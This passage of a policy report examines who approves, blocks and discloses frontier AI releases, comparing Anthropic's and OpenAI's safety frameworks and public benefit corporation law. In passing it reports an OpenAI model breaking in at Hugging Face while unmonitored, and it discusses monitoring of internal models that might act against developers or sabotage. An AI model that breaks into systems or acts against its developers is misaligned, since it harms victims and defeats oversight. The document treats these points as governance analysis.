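The two proposals complement each other. A governance map might show that Heron's head of research approves its internal use and that the chief safety officer can block it. The company's answers to Charnock and colleagues' questions might show that Heron is writing training code for its successor and running for hours without a human checking its work. A reader needs both disclosures to judge whether the chief safety officer could step in soon enough.

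### Who should see what, and whose names should appear?

Under both proposals, the public would learn less than a regulator or supervisor. Rosenbacke and colleagues would publish who holds each power but withhold the evidence. Charnock and colleagues would, for now, let each company decide what to make public, and they treat some details of internal governance structures as sensitive.

Other proposals rely more on confidential reporting. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the regulator the fullest report and the public a redacted summary. Information about malicious employees would go in a separate confidential annex, because describing how a company vets and monitors its staff could help someone evade those checks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) proposes confidential quarterly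 reports to the US federal government on how far companies have automated AI research and how humans oversee it.

Companies should make at least their standing rules public. Confidential reports reach people who may have the power to act on them, but they would not help a hospital deciding whether to buy Heron, or a journalist checking whether the company had quietly weakened its safety committee.

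Delaney and colleagues also propose two rules for improving a public summary. A report should include the strongest arguments against its conclusions and explain what it leaves out. Without an explanation, readers can't tell a deliberate omission from something the company never examined.

The proposals also differ on timing. Charnock and colleagues want a new report after any significant change in how a company uses its internal models, and at least every 90 days. Delaney and colleagues would give a company 14 days to report a change that undermines its case that a model is safe to use, and would also require quarterly reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation would require companies to report material changes within four business days.

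Rosenbacke and colleagues require the names of individuals, not just a committee or job title. Charnock and colleagues ask only for the approximate number and seniority of people with access. Names make it harder to obscure who was responsible for a decision, but they can misrepresent a decision that a committee really did make. If Heron's board votes four to three to overrule its safety committee, naming only the chair would make a divided board's decision look like one person's choice. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that they don't want to hold one person responsible for an institution's failure, and that the record should preserve the wider chain of responsibility, but their requirement doesn't specify how to do this for a vote.

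The British bank rules allow people to share a responsibility if the firm explains how and why, and AI companies could take a similar approach. For a board decision, a company could publish the members, the vote and the name of the person responsible for carrying out the decision. If a single executive decides, it could publish just that person's name.

Combining the proposals with the bank rules gives a possible minimum:

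| Item | Public | Regulator or supervisor only |
|---|---|---|
| Governance map | Each power, its holder, who can override it, who can change the map, and earlier versions | Emergency procedures and access credentials |
| Decision register | The decision, who made it or how the body voted, the subject of any objection, whether anyone answered it, and the outcome | Evidence, full reasoning and objectors' names |
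| Two clocks | Both durations, their definitions, the completion rule and any changes | Raw logs |
| Internal use | Types of task, general safeguards, and who can approve or stop the use | Details of monitoring and staff access |
| Omissions | The reason and an end date | The withheld material |

### Would it work?

Nobody has tried this combination at an AI company. Rosenbacke and colleagues support their measures with governance theories and fifty older examples, from football referees to bank supervisors. They acknowledge that "none of these theories establishes that the proposed measures will work" and describe the examples as illustrations, not evidence that the same arrangements would suit AI. Some are examples of failure, such as Enron's auditor, which approved the company's accounts while Enron paid it millions. Charnock and colleagues built their list from earlier research, existing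 company reports and their own judgement, and didn't test it either.

The closest evidence on naming individuals comes from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had hidden behind collective decisions, and wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". Since 2016, Britain has required banks to assign specific responsibilities to named senior managers, whom regulators must approve. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, reported in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) that 94% of the senior managers it surveyed and around 95% of firms said they had seen positive changes in behaviour. Most of those consulted thought that individual accountability and the board's collective responsibility complemented each other.

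These results are encouraging, but the evidence is weak because the people under the rules were describing their own behaviour to their regulator, which was evaluating its own policy. The evaluation also found no clear sign that the rules had led to larger or more frequent pay adjustments. An Australian study, *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, drew on a survey and 41 interviews at 15 organisations under a similar law. It found that executives felt more accountable and managed risk more diligently, but much of its evidence also came from the people concerned.

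Naming individuals does not seem to have driven many people out of British banking. An interview study described in Oxford Law Blogs (2024) found that personal accountability put some candidates off, particularly for non-executive roles, but had little overall effect on recruitment and retention. The British authorities still want to halve the system's regulatory burden while keeping individual accountability, according to the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*.

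In both countries, the names came with legal duties and a regulator. An AI company that published names voluntarily would have neither, so the banking evidence supports naming people within an enforced system but offers little support for publishing names alone.

Recording objections might also change how people object. The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s, but members believed the tapes were later recorded over. In late 1993 they learned that full transcripts existed (LSE, 2015), so researchers could compare what members said before and after. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) used software to make this comparison in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*. They found evidence that publicity made members both more disciplined and more conformist, and their measure of influence suggests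 that the gain in discipline was the larger effect.

Less encouragingly, formal dissent became rare among the Federal Reserve's governors, who sit on the committee alongside the presidents of its regional banks. Calomiris (2020) reports that governors dissented 208 times between 1957 and 2013, but only four of those dissents came after 1993. Calomiris says that members settle potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. The timing alone doesn't prove that the transcripts caused the decline, but something similar could easily happen at an AI company. If Nair knew that her objection would make Moss look bad publicly, she might raise it privately and drop it before anyone recorded it. Withholding her name wouldn't remove that pressure, because Moss would still know who had objected.

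The numbers in a disclosure are also hard to interpret. If Heron's safety committee has stopped no releases, the company may have fixed every problem early, or the committee may be afraid to act. Five stops could mean that the committee supervises well or that teams did poor work beforehand. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise this and prefer to count the decisions that changed after a challenge, but that count has the same weakness, because it would include both a two-week delay and a corrected typing error. Readers can learn much more from the reasons for each change than from the total.

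Companies could game almost all of these measures. They could set the threshold for a stop so high that no model ever reaches it, define a review so narrowly that it ends on time, or encourage staff to raise objections that management can easily accept. Charnock and colleagues add that developers might treat a list of recommended disclosures as the most they should disclose rather than the least. Publishing the definitions, and every change to them, would reveal some of this. To detect the rest, an outsider would have to compare a sample of the records with what staff actually did.

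## What do companies' safety frameworks say about who approves a release?

Under their published safety frameworks, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have the final say on whether a model is safe enough to release. Anthropic's chief executive shares the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff gives advice that the chief executive can reject. Neither board normally has to approve a release in advance, though OpenAI's can reverse one.

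Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. The policy's web page, last updated on 2 December, still lists it as the newest version (Anthropic, 2026). Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework (2026) explains how the company's practices fit legal requirements in California and the EU, but describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

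### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic's most detailed procedure is for approving Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. They cover all its publicly available models and the riskier of its internal ones. If Anthropic had built Heron, the report on it would go through four steps:

1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
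3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the report and the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The board and the Trust therefore normally learn of a decision after the two executives have made it. But both must explicitly approve the report if an argument about what Anthropic calls marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision to proceed. For example, if Heron were dangerous, Anthropic might argue that releasing it would add little danger because competitors already offer similar models.

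This gives two bodies a veto in the cases where a company is most likely to talk itself into a risky release. However, the policy leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer would therefore help decide whether the argument about competitors played a major role, and so whether their own decision needs anyone else's approval.

The policy doesn't explain what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. It appears to require both to agree, which would let the officer block a release. The strength of that power depends on who appoints the officer and who can dismiss them, but the policy doesn't specify either. It describes the officer only as "a designated member of staff".

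Risk Reports also don't accompany individual releases. If Anthropic released Heron between two reports, and Heron was significantly more capable than the models whose risks the company had already analysed in public, Anthropic would have to publish a separate analysis. The policy doesn't extend the four steps to that analysis. The main evidence of who approved Heron's release would therefore be the policy's list of the officer's duties, which includes "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions".

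The rules on internal use are more specific. A Risk Report must cover an unreleased model if Anthropic determines that it could pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports, because it might act against its developers' intentions or could automate research. This includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic concludes that the model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of reaching that conclusion. Staff may already have been using the model for some time by then.

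The next Risk Report must then explain how Anthropic decided to use the model internally, and whether the decision still looks reasonable given what the company has since learned. This requirement is the part of the policy closest to the decision register that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, although Anthropic writes the account afterwards instead of opening a record before it acts. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has about a page on the review that precedes internal deployment.

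On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). During the pause, public releases will rarely require Anthropic to publish an analysis, so what outsiders learn about its newest models will depend largely on the regular reports and on whether Anthropic judges an internal model to be significantly riskier than its predecessors.

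The policy is thinnest on training. The officer approves "relevant" development decisions, but there is no separate approval for starting a training run.

Outsiders have a limited role. Anthropic must commission an external review if a report covers a model that can automate AI research, as the policy defines it, and the public version omits information a researcher would need to judge the risk. The Trust can also request a review of any report, and it must approve the reviewers. Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust receive it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They therefore usually comment on a decision that the chief executive and the officer have already made. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete these reviews before the board and the Trust consider the report.

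Staff can also report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, and they don't have to send the report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If it is about the officer, at least one of the possible recipients must be a board member. The board receives quarterly updates on staff reports, including those Anthropic couldn't substantiate. This is a useful safeguard because the board would otherwise depend heavily on the two people whose decisions it oversees.

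### How OpenAI decides

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI first classifies a model's capabilities in three areas: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create unprecedented ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

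For Heron, the steps would be roughly these:

1. Staff test Heron and write a report on its capabilities.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior OpenAI staff, considers whether Heron has reached a threshold. It can ask for more research.
3. If Heron has reached one, staff write a second report on the safeguards. The group assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation.
4. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, approves or rejects the recommendation.
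5. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can demand information. The board can reverse the decision.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the leadership, which decides. Under the test Rosenbacke and colleagues use, the group therefore can't stop a release. A chief executive who disagreed with all its members could still release Heron, at least until the board stepped in.

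The board's power to reverse a decision is broader than anything in Anthropic's policy, because it doesn't depend on the reasons for the decision. But the board has to find out in time to prevent harm. If OpenAI released Heron on a Monday and the committee reviewed the decision two weeks later, the board could withdraw the model but couldn't undo any harm users had already caused.

The delay to Astra offers some evidence about how the framework works in practice. OpenAI announced its doubts about the model on 7 August 2026 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had become its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

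In between, OpenAI changed how it trained models. Constantin reports that it paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and put its largest training run on hold. It also required new monitoring for its most capable training runs, which adds about 20% to the computing power they need. OpenAI probably would not have accepted the pauses and extra computing if it didn't take its framework seriously, though the break-in at Hugging Face had given it a reason to act whatever the framework required.

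OpenAI's August announcement shows how little readers can learn from such statements about who decided. OpenAI said that test results and expert assessments "have led us to conclude last night" that it could not rule out critical capabilities. "Us" could mean the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive or both, and readers can't tell from that sentence whether anyone disagreed.

The Hugging Face case also shows that a procedure like this can fail at the start if staff underestimate what a model can do. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke in because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's abilities. If staff think Heron is harmless, nobody writes a safeguards report and the chief executive never has to accept or reject a recommendation.

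So it matters who produces the estimate. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whoever is right, a company could reorganise the people who test its models without changing the text of its framework.

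### The two procedures side by side

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who assembles the evidence? | Internal experts | Staff who test the model and its safeguards |
| Who advises? | Colleagues and usually some outside experts | Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designated person |
| Who can overrule them? | The board and the Trust can each refuse approval if the case relies heavily on competitors' behaviour | The board can reverse any decision |
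| What does the board hear? | The decision, the report and internal comments, after approval; quarterly updates on suspected breaches | Its safety committee oversees the process and can demand information |
| Does the framework cover training? | Partly: the officer approves "relevant" development decisions | Yes, for models at the Critical threshold |
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, for models that Anthropic judges significantly riskier than earlier ones | Yes, for important internal agents that greatly advance capabilities |
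| Can the company depart from its stated safeguards? | Yes, but it must report noteworthy changes | It may relax requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and must say so publicly |
| Who changes the framework? | Chief executive and officer propose; the board approves after consulting the Trust | Safety Advisory Group recommends; leadership decides |
| What does the company publish? | Risk Reports, with some redactions | Test findings with each major model release |

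Anthropic's board also has ordinary legal authority over the company's officers, so it could order the chief executive to withdraw Heron even though the policy describes no procedure for doing so. The table shows only what each framework provides for, and a board may be able to do more.

The most important difference is probably who can change the rules. OpenAI's chief executive can approve an amendment to the framework that limits the chief executive's own decisions, though the board can reverse it. At Anthropic, the board must approve an amendment before it takes effect, so if Heron failed a test, the chief executive couldn't rewrite the policy alone in order to release the model.

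### Amendments and the promise to pause

Anthropic's board has used this power often. The company published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

The February version changed the most. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic expects to meet many of its recommendations for the industry but won't promise to follow them on its own.

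Anthropic now promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has a significant lead over its competitors, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. In other situations, it can pause but doesn't have to.

Anthropic's reason for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, the least careful companies may set the pace. The argument is serious, and a rigid promise could well do harm if no other company made one. But the change also affects what approving a release means. An executive who approved Heron without the required safeguards would have broken a rule under the old policy, but under the new one might only have made a judgement that critics dislike, which is much harder for outsiders to challenge.

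Several of the later amendments were small, and not all of them weakened the policy. In April, the Trust gained the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic stopped promising to show complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular security clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees and give the other cleared staff a minimally redacted version. Anthropic said that a growing company has to restrict some highly sensitive information.

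Outsiders can find all these changes because Anthropic publishes old versions of the policy, a log of amendments and copies with the edits marked.

The log also contains a rare account of a company breaking its own rules. After the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) listed four ways it had fallen short. For example, it had completed one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It judged that none of these lapses posed more than minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed work.

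That may have been sensible, but the same company missed the deadline, assessed the consequences and doubled the time allowed. Outsiders could notice this because the company published the lapse, but they had no say in it.

### Do companies publish objections?

Neither framework commits the company to publishing objections raised before a release. At Anthropic, internal comments on a Risk Report go to the chief executive, the officer, the board and the Trust. In the public version, Anthropic must explain why it believes the benefits justify the risks and disclose where it has removed material, but it doesn't have to disclose that an employee thought the assessment was wrong.

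A company can choose to publish such criticism. Anthropic (2025) released a trial report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4, including reviews by an internal team that looks for weaknesses in Anthropic's safety work and by outside evaluators at METR. However, Anthropic had already concluded that the model was below the relevant threshold, so nothing in its policy depended on the report. Criticism is easier to publish when it can't affect a release. The table of contents of the August 2026 report lists a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, but a model's review can't replace a human colleague's objection.

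Under Anthropic's policy, an outside firm checks about once a year whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures, but Anthropic doesn't promise to publish the result. If the company confirms a breach that creates a serious safety risk, it must promptly notify the board. It "may" also tell the public, but it doesn't have to.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Anthropic's Risk Reports but changed his mind after reading the August edition. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he writes that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad as the ones Anthropic described, but wouldn't have expected the company to reveal them all. He adds the condition that Anthropic isn't leaving out the worst. Readers of the public version can't rule that out, though employees who see the full report might notice.

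OpenAI's recent publications describe its safeguards in some detail. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers research, internal deployment and external deployment, with containment, monitoring and protection against misuse at the stages where each applies. This helps readers judge what could go wrong with a model like Heron, but they need a different kind of record to learn whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended a release and whether the leadership followed its advice.

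### How twelve frameworks compare

The most detailed comparison across the industry is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, published in December 2025. It scores the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria. Each of the 780 scores comes with supporting quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company can identify exactly which judgement it disputes.

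The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions. The researchers adapted the criteria from practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

These very low scores depend on the standard SaferAI used. It compared a young industry with industries that have had decades to learn from accidents, and it based its criteria on a risk management proposal that some of the same researchers helped write. Another group might have chosen other criteria or scored more generously. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involved subjective judgement and that low scores may be natural for such a new field.

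Comparing the companies with each other avoids part of this problem. A company that adopted the best practice found among the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, where such a company would have scored 75% and the median was 20%. Companies can write down who can veto a release without any new science, though they may need it to estimate the chance that a model will deceive its developers.

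Most of the frameworks didn't make clear who had the final say or a veto, and they used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, the staff who check whether a company follows its own procedures.

Only Anthropic described an executive in charge of risk in any detail, and it scored 75% on that criterion. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each received 25% for mentioning a similar role without explaining it. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and OpenAI received no credit. Readers of those four companies' frameworks at the time couldn't have identified a senior executive whose main job was to manage this kind of risk, or learned whether that person could stop a release, though some of the companies may well have had such an executive.

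The researchers also warned that several companies measured their risks against those of competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. Two months later, Anthropic made its own promises to delay depend more on what competitors do. It requires the board and the Trust to approve decisions that rely heavily on reasoning about competitors, which partly addresses the concern. The study's 34% applies to the policy that Anthropic replaced with this amendment.

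The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes another well-known comparison, the AI Safety Index. SaferAI's researchers describe it as covering 33 indicators in six areas, many of them about matters outside the frameworks. It therefore covers more of a company's safety work but gives less detail on what the company's framework commits it to. The institute also takes public positions on the companies it grades. In November 2026 it criticised Anthropic for racing to build AI that can improve itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Its grades may still be sound, but the evidence behind each one is worth checking.

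### What a score measures

SaferAI's scores measure what companies have written. If Heron's developer had a chief safety officer who had blocked three releases, but its framework never mentioned the post, the developer would score nothing for having that officer. A rival could score well by describing a powerful safety officer in its framework, even if its chief executive ignored that officer. The researchers acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do, and that they checked whether a commitment was present without judging its quality.

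Scores also give companies a reason to write better documents, which is easier than changing how they make decisions. A company's score could therefore improve years before its practices do, or even if they never improve.

Anthropic uses automatic filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 until April 2026, these filters weren't running on about 133 million conversations between its models and its contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the middle of this period, SaferAI published its scores and ranked Anthropic first of the 12 companies. SaferAI's researchers couldn't have detected the problem from the policy's text, and the public found out only when Anthropic disclosed it in the August 2026 Risk Report.

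## What does public benefit corporation status require, and can it replace disclosure?

A company's board or managers can rewrite its safety framework, but its status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) is written into its certificate of incorporation and backed by state law. Anthropic has been a PBC since at least 2021, and OpenAI's operating company became one in October 2025. Delaware law requires a PBC's board to balance the public's interests with shareholders', but the board has wide freedom in how it does so and has to report the results only to shareholders. Directors don't have to put safety first, so outsiders still have reason to ask who approves each model.

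### What the board has to balance

Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines a public benefit corporation (PBC) as a for-profit company intended to produce a public benefit and to operate responsibly and sustainably. Its certificate of incorporation must identify it as a PBC and name at least one specific benefit that it will promote.

Almost any worthwhile aim qualifies as a public benefit. The benefit can be a positive effect, or a reduction in a negative one, on any group of people or interests other than shareholders in their capacity as shareholders. The statute's examples range from artistic to technological effects. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A purpose this broad rules out very little. If Heron's developer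 had the same purpose, it could use it to justify either releasing Heron, because hospitals would benefit, or holding Heron back, because criminals might benefit too.

Section 365 requires the board to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit. The law doesn't rank them or give any of them a minimum weight. A board that nearly always chose profit could still claim to have balanced all three, and a court would have little basis for disagreeing.

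The duty also falls on the board, which seldom decides whether to develop or release a model. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve releases, and at OpenAI the chief executive does. The directors must balance the three interests when they direct and oversee those executives, but the statute does not require a board vote before a model is released.

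### How the law protects directors

Directors of a PBC owe duties to the company and its shareholders, but not to members of the public, even those whom the company's decisions harm or its stated benefit is meant to help. A balancing decision satisfies those duties if the directors were informed and disinterested, unless it is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

Suppose the company's board had voted to release Heron after reading Priya Nair's objection that nine days of testing were too few. If a shareholder sued, the court would ask whether the directors knew the relevant facts, whether any of them had a personal conflict, and whether any sensible person could have made the same choice. It wouldn't decide whether releasing Heron was the right choice. The directors would probably satisfy the court, because they had read the objection and a reasonable person might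 accept close monitoring of a few customers in place of some of the tests.

Owning shares in the company doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest in balancing the interests involved, so a director with $50 million in shares could vote to release Heron without counting as conflicted just for owning them. If a director without a conflict fails to balance the interests properly, the law doesn't treat this as bad faith or disloyalty in deciding whether the company may shield that director from damages or cover their legal costs. Unless the company's certificate of incorporation sets a stricter rule, a director who gets the balance wrong is therefore unlikely to pay for it personally.

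### Who may sue

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and section 367 requires them to own, individually or as a group, at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they file. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%, as it is for any company worth more than $100 million.

Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, 19 November 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). At that price, $2 million buys about 20,600 shares. The close valued the company at $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, 2026), so a 2% stake would have cost about $26 billion. The rule for listed companies made the required stake about 13,000 times smaller. The same $2 million would have bought about 24,100 shares at the offering price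 of $83 and 17,900 at the day's opening price of $111.50.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* predicted that shareholders would have little interest in suing over unsafe but profitable conduct. That may well be true of most of Anthropic's shareholders, but now only a small group of them needs to be willing to sue, and a foundation worried about AI could afford the $2 million.

The group would also normally need to have owned shares when the company made the decision being challenged, which is one of Delaware's general conditions for suits on a company's behalf. Someone who bought Anthropic shares on 19 November couldn't ordinarily bring such a suit over a model the company released in October.

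Shareholders can use the same section to make the opposite complaint. Their financial interests are one of the three interests the board must balance, so an investor could argue that Anthropic gave up too much profit when it paused the release of new advanced models. The investor would face the same deferential test as the foundation.

People outside the company can't use section 367. If attackers used Heron to destroy a hospital's records, the hospital might have a claim under another law, but it couldn't sue the directors for failing to consider hospitals.

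To show that directors were badly informed or had a conflict of interest, a shareholder would also have to find out what the directors read, who briefed them and who stood to gain. Shareholders can demand board papers, but the demand has to be specific, which is hard when nobody outside the company has heard of the decision. With a public register of decisions, they would know which papers to request. Enforcing the balancing duty therefore depends partly on disclosure, so the duty can't fully replace it.

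### What the company has to report

At least once every two years, a PBC must give its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. Section 366 lists four parts:

- the objectives the board has set
- the standards the board has adopted to measure progress
- objective facts, based on those standards, about how well the company has met the objectives
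- an assessment of its success

The board chooses both the objectives and the standards, so it decides which facts the statement reports. Heron's developer could set the objective of making hospitals safer and measure its progress by how many hospitals use Heron. It could then report that 340 hospitals do and conclude that it had done well. The statement would appear to cover all four parts, but a shareholder who read it would learn nothing about the release that Nair opposed.

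A company's certificate or bylaws may require it to issue the statement more often, make it public, or use an outside standard or certification. Delaware doesn't require a PBC to do any of these or to have the statement audited. The statement also doesn't have to include who approves a model, who can block one, or whether anybody objected.

A PBC discloses less than a nonprofit in one respect. Willison (2026) points out that Anthropic, unlike a nonprofit, doesn't have to file public documents with the US tax authority every year. Readers can follow changes in OpenAI's mission through its nonprofit's tax filings. For Anthropic, Willison relied on certificates that someone else had obtained from the state of Delaware. The earliest, from 2021, promised to develop AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later ones use different wording. The change may not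 matter much, but people could see it online only because that person had requested the certificates and shared them.

PBC status doesn't require a company to publish its other governance documents either. Less than three weeks before Anthropic filed its prospectus, the pseudonymous writer loops noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that the agreement behind the Long-Term Benefit Trust wasn't public and that the Trust didn't have to make any public filings. An earlier version of Anthropic's certificate showed that certain matters required special approval, but the list of those matters was in a secret agreement, so readers couldn't tell what the veto covered.

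### The case for the form

The main advantage of public benefit corporation (PBC) status is that it gives directors a legal defence if they choose to forgo profit. Lawyers who helped design Anthropic's trust made this case in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), explaining that PBC status lets a board pursue shareholders' financial interests alongside the company's public mission and the interests of people it affects. Anthropic's founders didn't expect these aims to conflict much, because they thought a company could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales.

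This adds less than it may seem to, because the board of an ordinary Delaware company could also delay Heron. It could argue that a disaster would ruin the company, so caution serves shareholders in the long run. Courts rarely second-guess such arguments. PBC status matters more when a board can't plausibly claim that the safer choice is also more profitable.

The sale of a company is the clearest case. In Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter. In his view, even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, refusing his 2022 offer would have breached their duties to shareholders, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company. Directors of a PBC could have considered the effect on the public.

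Public benefit corporation (PBC) status partly protects against the takeover that Hart and Zingales describe, in which a bidder buys a responsible company in order to drop its restraint. A PBC's directors could lawfully turn the bidder down. But shareholders who want the bidder's money can usually elect directors who will accept the offer.

A second advantage is that a PBC states its purpose in a filed document. Ortutay contrasts this with Google, which featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus. The motto wasn't legally binding, and critics accuse Google of abandoning it. A PBC has to amend its certificate to drop or reword its purpose, which normally takes a shareholder vote and leaves a public record.

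Delaware has made that purpose easier to change. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) included a section on the votes required for certain amendments and mergers. The section with that number now covers only mergers and similar changes involving nonprofits. The ordinary voting rules apply unless a company's certificate requires a larger vote.

In October 2026 Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a fund for public purposes, subject to shareholders' approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. At the first-day valuation, 5% would be worth about $65 billion. Directors of an ordinary company who proposed giving away that much could expect a lawsuit, so PBC status probably made the decision easier.

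However, Anthropic owns the fund outright, so the company still controls the money. Giving away shares is also a different sacrifice from holding back a model, because a company could fund hospitals generously and still release Heron too early.

### Why Anthropic didn't think the form was enough

When Anthropic announced its trust in 2023, it explained why it wanted more than PBC status. It pointed out that only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and that companies often pay directors partly in shares. PBC status widens what directors may consider but changes none of this. Anthropic concluded that it doesn't make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders" or align their incentives with the public's interests.

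Anthropic expected ordinary company governance to serve the public badly because it expected AI to have unprecedentedly large externalities, including threats to humanity as a whole. Externalities are costs or benefits that a transaction imposes on people who never agreed to it. A hospital that dislikes Heron's risks can negotiate better terms or refuse to buy, but a town whose water supply fails because an attacker used Heron has no contract with the developer to negotiate.

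Anthropic had a reason to emphasise these weaknesses, because it was introducing a trust meant to fix them. But the legal point still holds, since directors owe the public no duty under section 365. The admission is also unusual for a company that presents its PBC status as a sign of its commitment to safety.

The explanation also gives an example of what PBC status allows: the board could weigh the wider effects of a decision about "whether to deploy a particular AI system". Three years later, Anthropic's policy leaves most such decisions to two executives, and the board learns of them afterwards. PBC status didn't prevent that arrangement, and someone who knew only that Anthropic was a PBC couldn't have predicted it.

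The trust makes a majority of the directors answerable to someone other than investors. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, see a danger in such arrangements, which they call the "Ben & Jerry's risk" after the ice cream company, according to Fortune (2026). They warn that people appointed to protect a mission may harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they intended. Fried doesn't think OpenAI's conversion to a PBC solves the problem. Fried and Reiter worry that these guardians have too much freedom, whereas Anthropic's concern was that directors weren't accountable enough to the public. None of them expects PBC status alone to produce good decisions.

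### What happened at xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, which makes it a useful test of how much outsiders can learn from that label. The Decoder reported at the time that Nevada's law was stricter than Delaware's because every year xAI had to have an outsider assess whether it was keeping its commitment to benefit society, and it had to publish a report on its impact.

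xAI gave up its public benefit corporation status in May 2024. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* cites records filed with Nevada's secretary of state and found by the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The change became widely known only in 2025, when CNBC reported it. According to a summary of CNBC's report on Dailymotion, experts noted that xAI had never published the impact reports expected of such a company. In May 2025, Musk's lawyer was still calling xAI a public benefit corporation in court papers against OpenAI.

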